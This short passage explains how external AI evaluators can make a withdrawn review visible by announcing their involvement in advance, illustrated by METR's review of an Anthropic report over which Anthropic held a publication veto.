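Evaluators can make a withdrawal visible by announcing at the start who is taking part. For example, when METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, Anthropic could veto publication, but it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. Outsiders could therefore have noticed if the review had never appeared.
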